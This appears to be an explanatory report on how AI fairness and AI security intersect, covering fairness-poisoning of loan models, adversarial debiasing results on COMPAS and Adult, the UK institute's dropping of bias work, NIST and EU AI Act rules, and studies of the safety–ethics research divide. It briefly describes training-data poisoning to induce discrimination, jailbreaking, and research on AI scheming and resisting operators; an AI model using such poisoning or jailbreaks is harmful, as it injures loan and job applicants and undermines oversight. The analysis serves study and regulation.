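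None of these studies reports a fairness-poisoning attack outside the laboratory. This is only weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because an attack's effects would look much like ordinary bias in the records. A bank that found its model refusing too many people from one postcode would probably suspect its own lending history before it suspected tampering by a competitor. Solans and colleagues point out that their method is useful even without an attacker, since it shows how much harm a few wrongly labelled records could do in the worst case.

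### Using an adversary to reduce bias

The same techniques can make a model fairer. Nalmpantis and colleagues reversed the influence attack so that the added records weakened the link between group and score. The resulting model is fair only by the measure they chose, and its designer has to justify training it on records of invented people.

*Adversarial debiasing* uses an opponent during training instead of adding records. One model predicts the outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay. A second model reads the first one's internal calculations and tries to guess the applicant's group. The first model learns to minimise

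penalty for predicting the outcome − λ × the second model's penalty for guessing the group,

while the second model keeps improving its guesses. A larger λ puts more emphasis on hiding the group. If no possible opponent could do better than chance, the predictions would satisfy demographic parity.

A model trained to defeat one opponent may still reveal race to another, as *Ethical Adversaries* (Delobelle, Temple and colleagues, 2020) found with the COMPAS data. The paper measured how often a classifier would rank a random member of one racial group above a random member of the other, where 50 per cent is guessing. The built-in opponent scored 44 per cent, so the method seemed to have worked. But a new classifier, trained afterwards on the same internal calculations, scored 92 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for a network with no debiasing. The training had defeated its own opponent but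 made race easier for others to detect. Similarly, some defences of image classifiers stopped only the attacks that their inventors had tried.

Delobelle and colleagues therefore added a second adversary, which creates altered records for adversarial training. The table compares an ordinary network, one with only the adversary that guesses the group, and one with both adversaries. The protected trait is race for COMPAS and sex for Adult.

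| Data and training | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal-opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, ordinary | 71.5% | 46.6 | 44.9 |
| COMPAS, group-guesser only | 56.7% | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| COMPAS, both adversaries | 79.4% | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| Adult, ordinary | 83.9% | 17.3 | 9.6 |
| Adult, group-guesser only | 61.2% | 5.9 | 6.1 |
| Adult, both adversaries | 81.4% | 3.1 | 17.9 |

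On COMPAS, the combination improved accuracy and nearly closed both the demographic parity gap and the equal-opportunity gap. However, the paper describes the COMPAS target in one place as reoffending and in another as the risk score itself, which would be easier to predict, so its 79.4 per cent accuracy is not comparable with other studies' figures. On Adult, the combination reduced the demographic parity gap but nearly doubled the equal-opportunity gap.

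On a third dataset, of German credit records, the network with only the group-guesser had no gap on either measure and was 71 per cent accurate. It had apparently given every applicant the same prediction, which is correct for about 70 per cent of those records but does not help a lender choose between applicants.

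## Institutions and research fields that joined or separated the two concerns

A poisoning attack that makes a model discriminate is easiest to catch if the people who guard the training data work with the people who compare the model's results across demographic groups. Governments and universities often separate these two jobs. In 2025 the British government removed bias from its AI institute's remit. The European Union had already covered both bias and attacks in a single law. At research conferences, AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers mostly write their papers separately.

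### From AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said it would explore every kind of risk, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Meyer (2025) reports in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute looked at whether AI could manipulate public opinion or reinforce biases in transport and emergency services, and invited grant applications on these topics.

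On 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

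Kyle also wrote that the institute would "not focus on issues such as bias or freedom of speech". He assigned bias to two other programmes in his department. The Fairness Innovation Challenge supports work on solutions to bias and discrimination, and the department's AI assurance work is meant to help the whole economy adopt AI safely and responsibly. He said the change matched what the public expected of such an institute, but cited no evidence.

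In the 2016 accident agenda, "security" covered attacks on machine learning systems, but most of Kyle's examples in this letter are of misuse, such as fraud, where the offender wants the AI to work well. Kyle also allowed for accidents, warning that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. (Before the letter, Meyer had thought that the institute was dropping the risk of AI escaping human control.) The institute would work on attacks with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the National Cyber Security Centre. Discrimination was the only one of the four kinds of harm (accident, attack, misuse and discrimination) that the institute explicitly gave up.

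Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute in London, objected that the government risked neglecting harms it had promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction could turn the public against the technology. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations".

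When the government announced the change, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Kyle also said that its work "won't change". Hogarth may well be right about the institute's priorities, but Sunak's statement and the grant programme show that bias had been part of its job. If bias was only a small part, dropping it changed little about how staff spent their time, but the government still withdrew a public commitment.

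The government did not immediately answer Meyer's question about who would monitor bias instead, and Kyle's letter answered it only in part. He told the institute to take a leading role in testing AI models, regardless of who made them, but he named nobody to test the same models for discrimination. Funding new remedies is useful, but it does not identify which models need them.

### The American consortium

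The US government also moved away from fairness and dropped the word "safety". In 2023 NIST, the federal standards agency, announced the AI Safety Institute Consortium, which brought together more than 280 organisations to develop guidelines and standards for measuring AI.

In March 2025, *Wired* magazine reported that NIST had sent the members a revised cooperation agreement. The earlier version had encouraged them to help find and fix discriminatory behaviour in models, for example by gender, race or age. The revised version removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills NIST asked of members, and made reducing "ideological bias" a priority. That phrase usually refers to a political slant in a model's answers, which is a different problem from discrimination, since a politically neutral model could still reject qualified women.

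In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium. It would continue some earlier work but focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. NIST divided the work among six task groups.

| Task group | Work |
|---|---|
| Testing, evaluation, verification and validation | Early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its design requirements and suits its purpose |
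| Annotation for AI risks and validity | Tools for assessing risks and impacts |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning and vulnerability to attack |
| Documentation cards | Standard templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests |
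| Chemical and biological security | Methods of evaluation relevant to chemical and biological security |

This list includes attacks and weapons but not discrimination. BENGAL has "bias" in its name, but it aims to make language models dependable enough for intelligence analysts, and its partner is IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. The more general groups could still address fairness, for instance by including the number of people from each ethnic group in a template for describing datasets. NIST's announcement doesn't require this, so it would be up to the members. Federal agencies had meanwhile reduced their enforcement of the rules on disparate impact in hiring and health care.

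### One European law for bias and attacks

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of *high-risk* systems to address both bias and attacks. Some systems are high-risk because they have a sensitive use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants or judging people's creditworthiness, which would include the bank's loan model. Others are part of products, such as medical devices, that already need safety checks under the laws listed in Annex I.

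The current text of the European Commission's *Article 10* covers the data that developers use to train and test a system. Developers must examine the data for biases that are likely to endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" of the people on whom the system will be used.

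Article 10 gives special attention to systems whose outputs affect their later inputs. The bank's model is one of these, because its refusals determine whose repayments appear in the next set of records.

Developers must also state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. The American health-care algorithm predicted cost instead of need. If its developers had written down the assumption that cost reflected need, an auditor could have checked whether it was true.

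Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Under the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, developers must take measures, "where appropriate", against data poisoning, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality and *model poisoning* (tampering with ready-made components used to build a new model). The Act sets no minimum robust accuracy and leaves the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions, which it says earlier research on the Act had largely overlooked.

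The competitor's invented loan defaults would fall under both articles. Article 15 would require the bank to protect its records from tampering, and Article 10 would require it to examine the same records for bias. Even if the bank's security staff missed the intrusion, the bias check might reveal that one postcode had suddenly gained hundreds of defaults.

Checking for bias can create a security risk. To compare groups, a bank may need to know its customers' ethnic origin or health, and a file with this information is a valuable target for theft. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the European Union's AI Act in July, permits developers of high-risk systems to use such data to find and correct bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, are inadequate. The developer must limit access, protect the data with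 state-of-the-art security, keep them from other parties, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers and users of other AI systems, but does not oblige them to look for bias.

The same amendment delayed the main duties. Articles 10 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products covered by Annex I. The EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up enforcement authorities.

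A developer that follows the official standards can presume that it complies with the law, so delays in publishing them matter. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. A developer that has sold even one unit of a model before the duties begin can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An employer could therefore still be using a hiring tool in 2029 that nobody has had to examine under Article 10.

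Large AI companies' safety rules mostly separate the two concerns. Many companies publish frameworks that state which dangerous abilities would make them add safeguards to a model or hold it back. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) notes that these frameworks concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that most have no threshold for discrimination. It mentions NVIDIA and Cohere as exceptions. NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale", which triggers a review by an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use.

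### Two fields with different histories

Researchers separated the two concerns before governments did. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) traced AI safety to the fear that very capable systems would escape their designers' control and cause human extinction. Research on fair machine learning began among data mining specialists and grew after ProPublica's report on COMPAS and after legal scholars argued that automated decisions could break discrimination law. It gained its own conference, now called FAccT, while AI safety researchers in 2021 still met mainly at workshops within larger conferences.

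Andrus and colleagues assign the word "accident" to a third field, which studies robots and other machines that work around people. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had used the word for all of AI safety. People in different fields could therefore agree that accidents were important while having different problems in mind.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics research. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and searched them for 114 keywords from AI safety and 102 from AI ethics. They then used a language model to remove papers that were not mainly about either subject, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

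They classified each paper as pure safety if it had only safety keywords, pure ethics if it had only ethics keywords, and mixed if it had both. Of the papers, 44.6 per cent were pure safety, 45.9 per cent pure ethics and 9.5 per cent mixed. They classified each author in the same way, using all of that author's papers, and drew a network of the 4,564 people who had written at least two papers, linking those who had written one together.

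Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1 per cent of collaborations were within one camp. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5 per cent, and for ethics researchers 68.2 per cent. It looks odd that the overall figure is higher than both, but a link between the camps counts once in the total and once for each camp. Suppose there are 100 links between two safety researchers. The separate figures then imply about 36 links between the camps and 77 between two ethics researchers, and the overall share within a camp is

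(100 + 77) / (100 + 77 + 36) = 83.1 per cent.

The match suggests that the calculation either left out mixed authors or assigned each of them to one side. Mixed authors made up 51 per cent of the network, so leaving them out would exclude the half most likely to cross the divide. But an author with ten papers on reward hacking would count as mixed after only one appearance of an ethics keyword such as "copyright".

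The separation was greater than chance would produce. When Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the authors' labels or rearranged the links, the share of links within a camp was significantly lower.

Their other measures are less convincing. They looked at chains of co-authors, in which each person has written a paper with the next. Chains of up to five steps connected 16.9 per cent of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5 per cent after random shuffling. But they connected only 15.0 per cent of pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher.

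Roytburg and Miller also conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few people. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors accounted for 58.0 per cent of the shortest chains between the camps, but the figure was still 52.9 per cent after shuffling. Most of the concentration therefore has nothing to do with safety and ethics, and probably arises because a few researchers write papers with many others.

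Co-authorship does not show whether people read each other's work. The study also omits journals, preprints, and the 2025 papers from NeurIPS and ICML, two of the largest conferences.

The study is only indirect evidence about security and fairness. Its safety keywords include "prompt injection", "adversarial testing" and "AI robustness", so many people who study attacks count as safety researchers, along with people who study accidents. The filter excluded papers about traditional cybersecurity. The published figures do not measure how often specialists in attacks work with specialists in discrimination.

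### What safety papers are about

Silva and Oduro studied the content of papers instead of their authors. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to assign each paper to one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explanation, or general machine learning. They then used a version of the same model to remove papers from the first two classes if safety or ethics was only a side issue, which left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

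| | Safety | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 318 (4.6%) |
| Papers in 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 1,213 (6.0%) |
| Published at machine learning and language conferences | 97.1% | 65.8% |
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Uses automated measurements | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Uses data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Audits a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

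The definitions produce part of this division. Silva and Oduro defined safety as research on aligning, understanding or securing highly capable systems. *Red-teaming*, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, therefore counts as safety when the target is a large language model. Research on the robustness of ordinary image classifiers counts as reliability, so most of the work on adversarial images, such as the panda misclassified as a gibbon, would count as neither safety nor ethics. Research on discrimination counts as ethics, even when the system is a large language model, unless the paper treats bias mainly as a safety problem of advanced models. Each paper gets only one class, even if it studies attacks and discrimination equally.

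The definition of safety also explains some of the growth, because the count started low when there were few highly capable language models to study in 2020. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, Silva and Oduro's method classified only 27.3 per cent the same way. Agreement was much higher for ethics, at 81.1 per cent of 2,091 papers.

Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Six of these mentioned it only as an attribute in a dataset, and none of the eight named Black communities. Silva and Oduro say that their definitions classify most research on race as ethics, and they offer three measures that they describe as independent of this classification. The count of 8 is one of them, but it does depend on the definitions, because papers about racial bias had mostly been classified as ethics already. The count does show that the remaining safety papers hardly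 ever mention race, even in passing. None of the 91 papers that evaluated harmful outputs or trustworthiness, where one would most expect a mention, discussed race substantially.

Another measure is authors' vocabulary. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers with a substantial focus on race, of which only 3 had abstracts that described the racial harm in the language of safety. The model recorded the vocabulary separately from the class, but it had access to each paper's class, which may have influenced its answers.

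The place of publication is a matter of record, so it depends least on the definitions. Three ethics conferences published 139 of the 254 papers, or about 8 per cent of their own output, although they accounted for only 2.5 per cent of all the papers in the study. The four machine learning conferences published 30, or about one in 1,800 of their papers. The comparison still omits any paper on race that the model had classified as reliability or general machine learning.

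The labels are fairly reliable. A second model agreed with the safety or ethics label on 98 per cent of papers. Agreement was lower, at 85 per cent, on whether the concern was central enough for a paper to stay in the study. But the models were given only titles and abstracts, so they would have missed a breakdown of results by race in the body of a paper.

Silva and Oduro interpret the results using the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argues that Western thought treats the well-off white man as representing all human beings. On this view, safety researchers call a harm a catastrophe if it would affect such a man and bias if it would not. The counts are consistent with this interpretation, but would look much the same if researchers simply sent papers on discrimination to the conferences that specialise in it.

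### Competition for money and attention

Many ethics researchers make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that work on extreme risks takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. The argument is partly a response to how some prominent researchers rank the problems. Silva and Oduro quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". However many people discrimination affects, it can never be the top priority if the worst imaginable outcome always comes first.

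People who worry about extinction can answer that a catastrophe would also kill the victims of discrimination, and that nobody could correct the mistake afterwards. They can also deny that one kind of research takes resources from the other. Ethics research grew from 4.6 to 6.0 per cent of papers at the ten conferences while safety research was also expanding. However, the share of ethics papers at machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2 per cent, and paper counts do not measure how funding was divided.

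Interpretability, red-teaming and training models to follow human intentions accounted for 72 per cent of the safety papers. Only 28 papers were about extreme risks: scheming and deception, controlling AI that might resist its operators, dangerous abilities, and biological risks. Companies publish a lot of this work outside conferences, so the true total is higher.

The British case is better evidence for the distraction argument, because a government institute stopped working on bias but continued working on extreme risks. But Kyle justified the change mainly by citing crime and national security, so the decision did not require any concern about human extinction.

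### Turning fairness into engineering

Some engineers have a different complaint about AI ethics, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument. They say a programmer can't tell from demands for "justice" or "inclusivity" what to change in a model, whereas a security team can work towards a target such as 90 per cent accuracy when an attacker may change each pixel by a stated amount.

Some demands for fairness are vague, but fairness researchers have had precise criteria for years. Checking whether false positive rates are equal across groups is as easy as calculating robust accuracy. No engineer could have settled which rate mattered in the COMPAS dispute, but security researchers make a similar choice when they pick a threat model.

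Some of the most effective remedies for discrimination involve little engineering. To remedy the discrimination in the health-care algorithm, its makers had to predict something other than cost, which required deciding what the programme was for. A public authority might decide not to use a system at all. An engineering team may not have the power to make either choice, which is a reason to involve the people who do.

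### Specialists and shared problems

Kyle's letter implies that separate bodies can do better work, and the case for this is strong. An institute that tests whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon needs secret information and close contact with the defence ministry. A body that investigates biased hiring needs employers' records, lawyers who know discrimination law and the trust of rejected applicants, who may not want to deal with an organisation tied to the security services. The methods also differ, as in Lin and colleagues' checksum example.

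Assigning security and fairness to separate bodies works only if there is a specialist body for each. A government does not divide the work equally if it gives one body the power to test models and leaves the other to hand out grants. In Britain, the obvious remedy would be to give an organisation, not necessarily the AI Security Institute, the job of testing advanced models for discrimination.

Separate bodies can also miss failures that involve both security and fairness. Silva and Oduro list studies which found that hate speech filters and methods for making language models less toxic harmed some racial groups, especially speakers of African American English. The studies presented this as an ethics problem, although safety measures had caused it. A team that measures only how much abuse its filter catches may never learn which groups' ordinary messages the filter deletes.

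Merging the institutions that handle security and fairness would not necessarily bring the two concerns together, because one organisation can have two departments that never speak to each other. The AI Act instead makes the developer responsible for both, and the developer can't pass the problem to another agency. Specialised regulators could then check the results.

Neither Article 10 nor Article 15 expressly requires a comparison of how well a system resists attacks for each group. A face recognition system could be equally accurate for two ethnic groups on ordinary photographs but resist attacks much less well for the smaller group. Its developer could examine the data for bias under Article 10, report the system's average resistance to attacks under Article 15, and never discover the difference.

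Roytburg and Miller recommend that the two fields share conference sessions, methods and tests. Some methods already transfer. Karvonen and Marks, for example, used interpretability research to reduce racial bias in hiring models. As a shared test, Roytburg and Miller suggest requiring a model to resist *jailbreaking* (attempts to make it ignore its restrictions) and meet a standard of group fairness. A model could pass both parts even if attackers could turn it against one group more easily than another. To detect this, testers would have to run the attacks and report the results separately for each group.
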